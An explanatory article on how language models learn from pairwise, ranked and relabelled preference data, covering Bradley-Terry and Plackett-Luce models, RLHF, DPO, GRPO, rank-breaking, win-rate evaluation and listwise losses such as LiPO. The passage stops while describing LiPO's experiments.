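# Learning from ranked or relabelled preference data in the alignment of language models

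## How models learn from comparisons between responses

Preference learning is the stage of a language model's training in which the model learns from judgements about which of its answers are better. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to continue text from the web. Continuing text is a different task from answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Developers fix this by training the model to imitate good answers, then use comparisons for qualities that are hard to write down, such as style. Usually a person or another model looks at two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers also use ranked lists of several answers, and old answers that someone relabels afterwards so that the model can learn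 something new from them.

A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is the text the model returns. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response for that prompt. Researchers use the term policy for the model viewed as a way of assigning probabilities to responses. Training changes the policy, so developers keep an unchanged copy from the start of training, called the reference model, and measure how far the policy has moved from it.

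One example will serve throughout. A user writes: explain to a new tenant how to bleed a radiator, in no more than five numbered steps. The policy produces four responses:

- A gives the correct procedure in five clear steps.
- B is just as correct and clear, but takes eight steps.
- C keeps to five steps and never says when to close the valve.
- D keeps to five steps and has the tenant unscrew the valve completely with the heating on.

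B breaks a formatting rule and is otherwise good. What a training method does with B depends heavily on the form of the data.

### From judgements to scores

Most methods assume that every response has a hidden score, and that people choose between two responses with some randomness. Under the Bradley-Terry model the chance of choosing one over the other depends only on the difference between their scores:

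P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so about 73 judgements in 100 favour A. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, since only the difference counts.

The assumption is stronger than it looks. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that if people choose A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.7, the formula implies that they choose A over C with probability 0.778. (The odds multiply, so 1.5 times 2.33 gives 3.5, and 3.5 / 4.5 is 0.778.) Real people's choices need not follow this rule. For example, a labeller may care about the step limit when two responses are equally correct but ignore it when one of them is dangerous.

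A reward model is a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number, the score. For each comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower, so training moves the scores towards the order people gave.

### From scores to a better policy

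Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to change the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. First, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. Second, contractors ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Third, the policy generated responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring responses more likely. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

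The third step maximises the average reward minus a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. To compute this divergence, take the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and average it over responses sampled from the policy. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, from which it started. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of response, and its scores are unreliable for responses very different from those.

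RLHF therefore needs a reward model and a loop in which the policy keeps generating new responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither. DPO starts from a known fact about the penalised objective. For any reward r, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

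π(y) = πref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response and Z is the rescaling constant for the prompt. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/πref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else:

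loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/πref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/πref(rejected))).

The implicit score of a response y is β log(π(y)/πref(y)). If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response B, their implicit scores are 0.069 and −0.069, and the gap of 0.139 corresponds to a preference probability of only 0.53. For a gap of 1, the probability of A relative to B must grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Over a response of 200 tokens, this is an increase of about 5% per token.

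Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's weight shrinks as the gap grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a gap of 1. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even when both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. Lambert considers this one of DPO's core weaknesses. Another is that the pairs usually come from earlier or different models, whereas RLHF scores the current policy's responses. Lambert still judges that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among DPO's many variants.

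*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled response with the others for the same prompt. PPO trains an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. It subtracts the mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation, and the result determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. Suppose an automatic check gives 1 to a radiator answer that is correct and within five steps, and 0 to any other. A gets 1 and the other three get 0, so the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the adjusted rewards are 1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. B is pushed down as much as the dangerous D. If all four had failed, every adjusted reward would be zero and the group would provide no training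 signal, which is a real risk on hard prompts even with the 64 samples per question used in *DeepSeekMath*.

### One prompt, three kinds of training data

The simplest record of the radiator example is a single pair in which A is labelled better than B. It requires one judgement and leaves C and D unused. The two responses differ in wording and length as well as in the number of steps, and the label does not show which of these differences made A better. DPO will lower the probability of B relative to A across all of B's tokens, including those that explain the procedure well.

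A ranking of all four, say A, B, C, D, gives more information. It implies six pairs, and B now loses one of them and wins two, which shows that the labeller preferred a sound explanation with too many steps to a poor one with the right number. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives six to 36 pairs, because this sped up the collection of comparisons. A ranking can be split into pairs or scored as a whole with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to ranked lists. Either way, a labeller has to read four responses carefully, and B's place depends on the labeller. One who takes the step limit literally would put B last, which would turn both of its wins into losses.

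The third use keeps the response and changes the prompt. If the step limit is removed, so that the request reads "explain to a new tenant how to bleed a radiator, in numbered steps", B satisfies it. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes a training method that removes the constraints a response failed to meet and also keeps the original prompt and response in the data. The rewritten prompt is an achieved instruction, meaning one that a past response satisfies. The idea is older than language models. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier form, hindsight experience replay, which relabels a run that missed its goal with the outcome it reached. Relabelled data do not teach the constraints that were removed, so B with its new prompt can teach a model to explain how to bleed a radiator but not to fit the explanation into five steps.

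Ranking and relabelling are easy to confuse because both get more information from the same four responses. Ranking adds judgements about more responses to the same prompt, while relabelling changes what a past response is judged against, or when it is judged. For example, a tenant might report a week later that the valve still drips, and someone could then mark A down under the original prompt. The two methods can also be combined. If labellers ranked the four responses again without the step limit, B might well come first, which would not contradict the first ranking because the prompt would be different.

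### Win rate and what it leaves out

Researchers usually evaluate the finished policy by its win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline model's response, averaged over a set of prompts. A model that equals the baseline scores 50%. Zhang and Ranganath argue that an evaluation should rise with the probability that the judge prefers the response, and should weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only win rate, or win rate with an increasing function applied to the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy, the share of stored pairs that a model scores in the right order, fails the second condition because the model may rarely write the responses in those pairs. The proof takes the judge's preferences as given, so win rate can still mislead if the judge is biased.

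Length is the best-known bias. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, uses 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each response with a baseline model's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise and then to be detailed, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They correct for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. With the same concise and detailed prompts, the baseline model's length-controlled win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the model rankings of Chatbot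 Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction is partial. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of one fine-tuned Llama 3 model still varied from 23% to 29%, depending on the length its instructions asked for. The regression also has no term for whether the user wanted a short answer, and in the radiator example B is worse only because the user did.

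### Data efficiency, signal quality and stability

Data efficiency is how much a model improves per unit of labelling effort, sampled responses or computation. Researchers usually measure it by plotting win rate against the number of units and comparing how many each method needs to reach the same win rate. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their method updates the policy as labels arrive and picks informative pairs to label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched RLHF on a fixed set of 200,000. The saving would be far smaller if counted in sampled responses, because the online procedure that the method builds on samples sixteen responses for each prompt it sends for labelling and has only two of them judged. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro both simulated the labels and computed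 the win rates, so the result shows fast learning of that simulator's preferences. Choosing what to label does seem to matter more generally. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that random choice of pairs did worse than adaptive choice when labelling budgets were small.

Signal quality is how well the training labels agree with what people would want on reflection. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they use agreement between labellers as a proxy. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same score gap and labellers chose independently under Bradley-Terry, that rate would imply a gap of about 1.6, with each labeller picking the better response about 84% of the time. Agreement rates don't measure mistakes that labellers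 share. The same project had labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the team cared most about those. Its training labels therefore departed by design from the team's considered aims, however well the labellers agreed. For relabelled data, signal quality depends instead on whether the response really satisfies its new instruction.

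Training is stable if it proceeds without collapse and leaves abilities outside the training data intact. To detect collapse, researchers track the win rate during training. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online RLHF algorithms improve for a while and then "tank". Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoids the crash but sacrifices some performance; the DeepMind team avoided it by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. To check other abilities, researchers use benchmarks that the preference data do not cover, since a win rate on chat prompts alone would miss a decline in them. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several such benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, which its developers called an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced this decline,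 and labellers liked the resulting model just as much.

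## What a full ranking tells that separate pairs do not

A labeller who ranks the radiator responses A, B, C, D answers six pairwise questions, and developers often record the ranking as six labels. These labels carry less information than six independent ones, because putting A above B and B above C already puts A above C. To work out how much the labels overlap, we need a model of how people produce rankings.

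### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response in the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and goes on until one is left. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(score). For K responses y1, y2, …, yK, listed from best to worst,

P(y1 over y2 over … over yK) = ∏ exp(r(yk)) / (exp(r(yk)) + … + exp(r(yK))),

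where the product runs over k from 1 to K. The last factor is always 1, and with two responses the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The labeller picks A first with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665, and then B ahead of C with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The next most likely order is B, A, C, at 0.216, and the reverse order, C, B, A, has probability 0.024.

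If three different labellers each judged one of the pairs, the chance that all three would agree with this order is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471. The two results are close, but the second calculation covers eight possible outcomes, and only six orders exist. The other two outcomes are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Each cycle has probability 0.064, so about an eighth of the total probability goes to outcomes that no ranking can produce.

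Under the Plackett-Luce model, any pair within a ranking, taken alone, follows the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking differs from a set of independent comparisons only because its pairs depend on each other.

A ranking cannot record a cycle, even when a person's preferences contain one. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) cites experiments in which people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Separate pairs can reveal such a cycle, but a labeller who has to produce a ranking must break it somewhere, and the data will then look consistent.

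### Near-duplicate responses

Plackett-Luce assumes that adding a response to the list leaves the odds between two others unchanged. The odds of picking A rather than C as the best are exp(r(A) − r(C)), whatever else is on offer. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give an equivalent description that makes the assumption easier to judge: add random noise to each score, independently for each response, and sort the results. (The noise has to follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution.)

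Plackett-Luce assumes independent noise, which is a poor description of responses that are nearly the same. Suppose A scores 1 and C scores 0, so a labeller prefers A 73% of the time. Now add A2, a copy of A with "first" changed to "to begin", which also scores 1. Plackett-Luce gives C a probability of 1 / (1 + 2.72 + 2.72) = 0.155 of coming first and 0.227 of landing between A and A2. But a labeller who prefers C to A will almost certainly prefer it to A2 too, so C should come first about 27% of the time and almost never land in the middle.

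This affects the scores that a reward model learns. If labellers always keep the two copies, A and A2, together, fitting Plackett-Luce to a large number of their rankings gives a gap of 1.33 between A and C instead of the true 1, which corresponds to a 79% preference for A instead of 73%. Splitting the same rankings into pairs recovers the right gap, because A and A2 each beat C in 73% of the rankings. Splitting counts one judgement twice and so overstates the amount of evidence, but the scores, which the policy learns from, are still right.

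Responses sampled from one policy often differ only in wording, so near-duplicates will be common in ranked lists unless someone filters them out.

### How many comparisons a ranking is worth

A list of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. A ranking of four responses is one of 24 possible orders, so it carries at most log2(24) ≈ 4.6 bits, while six independent comparisons can carry 6 bits. For nine responses, a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons can carry 36.

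A developer wants to know how precisely the data determine the scores, but bits measure only how many orders are possible. Statisticians measure this precision with Fisher information, the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood. When four responses have equal scores under Plackett-Luce, the slope with respect to one response's score is 0.75 if that response comes first, 0.42 if second, −0.08 if third and −1.08 if last, so the variance is 0.48. Six independent comparisons, one for each pair, would include the response three times, each time with a slope of 0.5 or −0.5, so the variance would be 0.75. The ranking therefore has 64% of the information of the six comparisons, or as much as about 3.8 of them.

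A ranking of K responses is worth 2(K − H) comparisons, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. A ranking of nine is worth 12.3 comparisons, about a third of the 36 pairs it contains. The value of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to its length, while the number of pairs grows with the square of its length. These figures assume that the responses have equal scores and that the Plackett-Luce model is correct. Near-duplicate responses would lower them.

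Ranking reduces how much a labeller reads but adds decisions, so whether it saves time depends on which takes longer. A ranking of four requires reading one prompt and four responses, while the equivalent 3.8 separate comparisons require reading about eight responses, and several prompts if the comparisons come from different ones. In the worst case, sorting four responses takes five decisions, because four yes-or-no decisions can distinguish only 16 of the 24 possible orders. Sorting nine takes at least 19 in the worst case, compared with 12.3 for the equivalent separate comparisons. Ranking should therefore be a good use of time for long responses that are easy to tell apart, and a poor one for short responses of similar quality. Separate comparisons can also cover more prompts, which matters if the reward model has to work on prompts it has never seen.

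Measured times would settle this, but they are scarce. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, states that ranked lists burden annotators more than pairs and carry richer information, but it quantifies neither. Khetan and Oh mention a finding from crowdsourcing that people are more efficient at comparing items in batches than at producing a full ranking or picking a favourite. People can also keep only a limited number of responses in mind. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cite advice to ask people for preferences over no more than seven options, though InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine.

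Agreement rates between labellers show no sign that ranking made people's judgements noisier. Ouyang and colleagues compare the 72.6% agreement among their labellers, who ranked lists, with 73% in an earlier summarisation project, whose reward model learned from comparisons of two outputs. A second group of labellers, who had passed no screening test and produced none of the training data, reached 77.3%. The evidence is weak, though, because the two projects used different tasks and the 73% came from researchers instead of contractors. A proper test would have the same people judge the same responses both in ranked lists and in separate pairs.

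Single comparisons can also be used to build a ranking. *Listwise Reward Estimation*, a method for training agents on preferences, keeps a sorted list of past trajectories and places each new one by binary search, comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the correct half, and so on. Placing a trajectory takes about two comparisons. *Listwise Reward Estimation* defines feedback efficiency as the number of preference pairs divided by the number of judgements, which can be very high for a long list. By the argument above, that ratio exaggerates the gain, since most of the pairs follow from the others. One mistaken judgement early in the search can also put a trajectory in the wrong half of the list and produce many wrong pairs.

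### What OpenAI did with its rankings

Splitting a ranked list into the pairs it implies is called rank-breaking. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each response in a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled data updates the model on the same text eight times.

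The team's solution was to put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch element and average their losses:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

The reward model then scores each response once and reuses that score in every pair that includes the response. A list of nine takes nine passes through the model instead of 36. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably.

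Averaging also stops prompts with more responses from contributing more to the loss simply because they produce more pairs, as Lambert notes. This correction may go too far, since a list of nine now has the same total weight as a list of four, although it is worth about three times as many comparisons. That is a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding the overfitting, but weighting lists somewhere between equally and in proportion to their number of pairs would use the longer lists better.

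The resulting reward models predicted people's choices about as well as people predicted each other's. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

### Fitting the whole ranking or its pairs

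OpenAI's loss treats the pairs as if they were independent. The alternative is to fit the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. Zhu and colleagues compared the two mathematically, assuming mainly that people's rankings follow Plackett-Luce exactly and that the true score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. For a language model, the linear assumption amounts to training only the last layer and freezing the rest of the network. OpenAI trained all the layers of InstructGPT's reward model.

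They first show that both estimators converge to the true weights as the number of rankings n grows. The error shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), where δ is the probability that the bound fails, so halving the error takes about four times as many rankings. The error measure ignores any direction in which the compared responses never differed, since the data contain no information about it. Rank-breaking converges despite its false assumption because each pair, taken alone, follows Bradley-Terry. The bounds get worse very quickly as the allowed range of scores widens, because when one response nearly always wins, its wins reveal little about how much higher its score is.

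The second result is that the full-ranking estimator has lower asymptotic variance, so its estimates scatter less around the truth when n is large. Zhu and colleagues checked this by simulation. They drew random features and weights in three dimensions, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted both estimators. Both converged, but the full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine responses. The rankings were generated from the Plackett-Luce model, so the simulation did not test what happens when real people's rankings depart from it.

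When all responses have equal scores, the advantage of fitting the full ranking can be calculated exactly. A ranking of four responses provides the equivalent of 3.6 independent comparisons with rank-breaking and 3.8 with the full-ranking estimator, so a developer who splits the rankings into pairs would need about 6% more rankings for the same precision. With nine responses, the values are 10.8 and 12.3, and the developer would need 14% more. The gain is modest and can come with a bias. In the near-duplicate example, fitting the whole ranking overestimated the gap by a third, and more data would not have corrected the error.

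Other theoretical work suggests that the choice matters little for complete rankings. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) derives error bounds for both approaches and finds them comparable. Khetan and Oh explain that for rank-breaking (splitting a ranking into pairs) to be safe, each response that serves as a reference point must be compared with everything ranked below it, and those pairs must have equal weight. A complete ranking split into all its pairs meets this condition. Incomplete rankings may not, and then the error can persist even with unlimited data.

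Score estimates that are accurate on average can still lead to a poor policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a greedy policy, one that always picks the response with the highest estimated score, falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected reward for any number of comparisons above one. This happens because the data rarely cover some responses. If such a response wins its only comparison by luck, its estimated score can be far too high, and the greedy policy will choose it.

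Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. They take all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the data, judge each policy by the least favourable of them, and pick the policy that does best. This makes responses with little data behind them much less attractive. With pessimism, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their simulations, with 100 repetitions at each sample size, confirmed both results. They see the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model in RLHF as a practical form of the same idea. Longer rankings don't remove the need for pessimism, because they help only with the responses that appear in them.

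### Fewer queries, but not in proportion to the pairs

A different way to measure the benefit is to ask how many times a learner must consult a person. Wang and colleagues study a learner that keeps a set of plausible reward functions and asks for help only when they disagree about a new trajectory. It then requests m comparisons between that trajectory and a fixed baseline. They prove that, if each query returns a ranking of K items, the number of queries needed is at most of the order of

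d² / (α² g² min(K, m)),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d measures how complex the possible reward functions are, α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into preferences, and g is the error in the rewards that the learner can tolerate. For lists shorter than m, the bound falls in proportion to K.

The proof fills the list with K/2 copies of the new trajectory and K/2 copies of the baseline. Under Plackett-Luce, pairs with no item in common are independent, so one ranking gives K/2 independent comparisons. This is an extreme case of the near-duplicate problem, because a person faced with four copies of one response and four of another would decide once and repeat the answer. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone would rank the copies independently, and suggest that the saving may be an artefact of the model.

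Two results on a simpler problem don't depend on copies. In this problem, a learner tries to find an item close to the best of n by repeatedly showing someone k items at a time. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that if the person names only the winner, the number of rounds needed in the worst case is of the same order as with pairs, however large the set. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, show that if the person instead ranks the top m items, the number of rounds falls by a factor of m, and that no method can do better. The ranking therefore matters more than the size of the set. They also find that when one item is far better than all the others, larger sets do save rounds even if the person names only the winner.

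All of these savings grow in proportion to the length of the ranking rather than the number of pairs, as in the Fisher information calculation.

Theory was slower to show that full rankings benefit reward learning in general. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for the full-ranking estimator grows with K², which would make longer rankings look harmful, but they consider the bound loose. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, object that guarantees of this kind do not improve with longer feedback and can even get worse. According to a summary by Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Lee and colleagues' analysis shows that efficiency improves with length if the learner selects informative items to rank. Lee and colleagues also found that rank-breaking was faster to compute than fitting the whole ranking and performed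 better in practice.

### Whole-ranking losses in practice

The best-known language models trained with a Plackett-Luce reward model are Starling 7B and 34B, which Lambert describes as popular early examples of RLHF. Their developers used Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. Once trained, such a reward model scores each response as other reward models do. Some later methods apply a ranking loss directly to the policy. Starling showed that the approach works for full-sized chat models. Testing whether it works better than rank-breaking requires training with both losses on the same kind of rankings.

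Katkuri and colleagues did this in 2026 with a simulated robot arm instead of a language model. The arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. It made one attempt per round, and GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can read images, ranked randomly chosen pictures from past attempts by how close they were to the goal. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used its rewards to train the arm's policy. A run had 200 rounds. The arm explored without feedback for the first 18, and GPT-5.6 Luna then produced four rankings per round, 728 in all.

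One set of runs fitted whole rankings of three, four or five images, and another split rankings of the same length into pairs. A third used 728 ordinary comparisons of two images. The team also tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses two queries per pair, one for a written analysis and then one for the label, for a total of 1,456. They ran every condition with five random seeds and tested each final policy on 20 attempts. The table shows the average success rates in percent.

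| Training signal | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rankings of 3 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Whole rankings of 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Whole rankings of 5 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Single comparisons | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Oracle baseline | 86 | 100 | 88 |

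Averaged over all tasks and lengths, training on whole rankings succeeded 52% of the time and training on split rankings 54%. Only one of the nine direct comparisons between the two losses was significant before correction. With rankings of five on the button task, the whole-ranking loss won by 26% to 7% (p = 0.045, or 0.405 after correction for the number of tests). Katkuri and colleagues mention the correction but still present this result as evidence that keeping the whole ranking can help, though it is better treated as noise. The experiment was also far too small to detect the advantage that theory predicts. For lists of three to five, rank-breaking should need only 4% to 9% more rankings than the whole-ranking loss, and the standard errors in the table's averages reach 22 percentage points.

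The comparison with single pairs is more informative because theory predicts a large difference. A ranking of five contains ten pairs and should be worth 5.4 comparisons. Yet with the same number of queries, the arm succeeded 55% of the time on average using single comparisons, slightly more often than with either kind of ranking. On the drawer task, both pairwise methods beat every whole-ranking condition. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking length was competitive in each task, but picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results favours rankings. Perhaps the number of labels didn't limit the arm's performance, or perhaps the model ranked five similar images less accurately than it compared two. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

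Cutting the feedback to one ranking of three images per round hurt performance. On the drawer task, success fell to 49% with whole rankings and 55% with split ones, and both methods failed completely on at least one seed. The team then chose the images so that each ranking covered different stages of the task. With whole rankings and three seeds, this raised success from 27% to 93% with no extra queries. Three seeds are very few, but the effect is much larger than any difference between the two losses. The result also fits the condition in Lee and colleagues' analysis that the items must be informative. Images from different stages are easy to put in order, and they are unlikely to be near-duplicates, which Plackett-Luce handles badly.

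## Training objectives for ranked lists

A reward model fitted to rankings still requires a second stage to train the policy with its scores. DPO avoids this stage for pairs by giving each response an implicit score, β log(π(y)/πref(y)), and several methods do the same for lists. Their losses differ, but experiments suggest that the choice of loss matters less than whether the policy learns from the whole list or only two of its responses.

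### Responses as search results

Search engines solve a similar problem by using a ranking model to score each document for a query, then showing the documents in order of score. Training such a model on queries whose documents have relevance labels is called learning to rank. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) treat the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. The policy serves as the ranking model because its implicit scores put the responses in order, so any learning-to-rank loss can train it. They call this general approach listwise preference optimization (LiPO).

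The training step doesn't use a reward model, but it needs responses that a person or a model has already labelled. A person's ranking is enough for losses that use only the order of the responses. Other losses need a number for each response. To get this number, Liu and colleagues average the probabilities that the response would beat each member of the list, counting the comparison with itself as 0.5.

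Some reinforcement learning methods are also called listwise. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, describes an online method that learns from rewards for a group of responses instead of from ranked preference data.

### Five losses for one list

In the formulas below, s is a response's implicit score and ψ is its label, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for better responses.

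The all-pairs logistic loss applies DPO to every pair in the list:

loss = sum over pairs with i better than j of log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

This objective is exactly DPO when there are two responses. For the four radiator responses, it has six equally weighted terms, so it amounts to rank-breaking without a reward model.

The hinge loss replaces the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at zero:

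loss = sum over pairs with i better than j of max(0, 1 − (s_i − s_j)).

Two early alternatives to RLHF, SLiC and RRHF, use losses of this type. SLiC learns from pairs, while RRHF compares every pair in a list labelled by a reward model. The formula above follows LiPO's version, which measures probabilities relative to the reference model. A pair stops contributing to the loss once the better response's score exceeds the other's by 1. At the β of 0.05 used in LiPO's experiments, this requires the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's to grow by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. Over 200 tokens, that is an increase of about 10% per token.

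The full-ranking likelihood applies the Plackett-Luce model to the implicit scores. With the responses numbered from best to worst,

loss = −sum over k of log(exp(s_k) / (exp(s_k) + … + exp(s_K))).

Rafailov and colleagues derived this listwise version of DPO in their original paper but ran no experiments with it. Preference ranking optimization (PRO) uses the same likelihood.

The softmax loss turns the labels into shares and trains the policy to match them:

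loss = −sum over k of (ψ_k / (ψ_1 + … + ψ_K)) · log(exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))).

The loss is lowest when each exp(s_k) is proportional to the label ψ_k. If one response's label is twice another's, its score should therefore end up 0.69 higher, and the loss does not push the two scores further apart.

LambdaLoss returns to pairs but gives each one a weight, Δ:

loss = sum over pairs with i better than j of Δ_ij · log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))),

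Δ_ij = |2^ψ_i − 2^ψ_j| · |1/log2(1 + rank_i) − 1/log2(1 + rank_j)|.

The first factor is large when the two responses' labels differ a lot, and the second is large when one response is near the top of the list and the other is well below it. The ranks come from the policy's current scores, so a pair's weight can change during training and depends on every other response in the list. LiPO-λ trains a policy with this loss.

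### Clear differences and near-ties

A loss that uses only the order of responses ignores how far apart their labels are. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two lists, one with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The best response is far better than the worst in the first list, while all three are about equally good in the second. The full-ranking likelihood, the all-pairs logistic loss and the all-pairs hinge loss each give the two lists the same loss and change the policy in the same way for both.

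If the policy already ranks both lists correctly, LambdaLoss gives the pair formed by the top and bottom responses about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second. The two responses are in positions 1 and 3, so the position factor is 1/log2(2) − 1/log2(4) = 0.5 in both lists. The label factor is 2^0.99 − 2^0.01 = 0.979 in the first list and 2^0.51 − 2^0.49 = 0.0196 in the second. Multiplying the factors gives weights of 0.490 and 0.0098.

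LiPO's labelling scheme can't produce labels quite this extreme. With three responses, the highest possible label is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83 and the lowest is 0.17, which would reduce the ratio to about 34.

The softmax loss also distinguishes the two lists. At the start of training, when every implicit score is 0, it pushes the top response's score up 49 times as hard in the first list as in the second. Yet it did badly in LiPO's experiments, so a loss that uses the size of the labels is not necessarily effective. Liu and colleagues suggest that softmax works best when only a few items are relevant, as with clicks on search results. Responses sampled from a policy are mostly plausible, so their labels are spread more evenly.

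How much weight a loss should give to large label differences depends on how reliable the labels are. Small differences are often noise, and LambdaLoss sensibly ignores most of them. But if the labelling model strongly prefers long answers, it might put the eight-step radiator response, B, far above the correct five-step one, A. LambdaLoss would then give this mistaken pair a large weight, whereas the all-pairs loss would count it as one of six pairs.

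### What LiPO's experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared these losses using T5, a family of Google language models that was already old in 2024. For each prompt, a fine-tuned policy with 770 million parameters generated eight responses. The prompts came from a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise and a dataset of conversations in which people asked Anthropic's assistant for help. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, then labelled the eight responses by comparing them with one another. Its choices matched held-out human judgements 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on dialogue.

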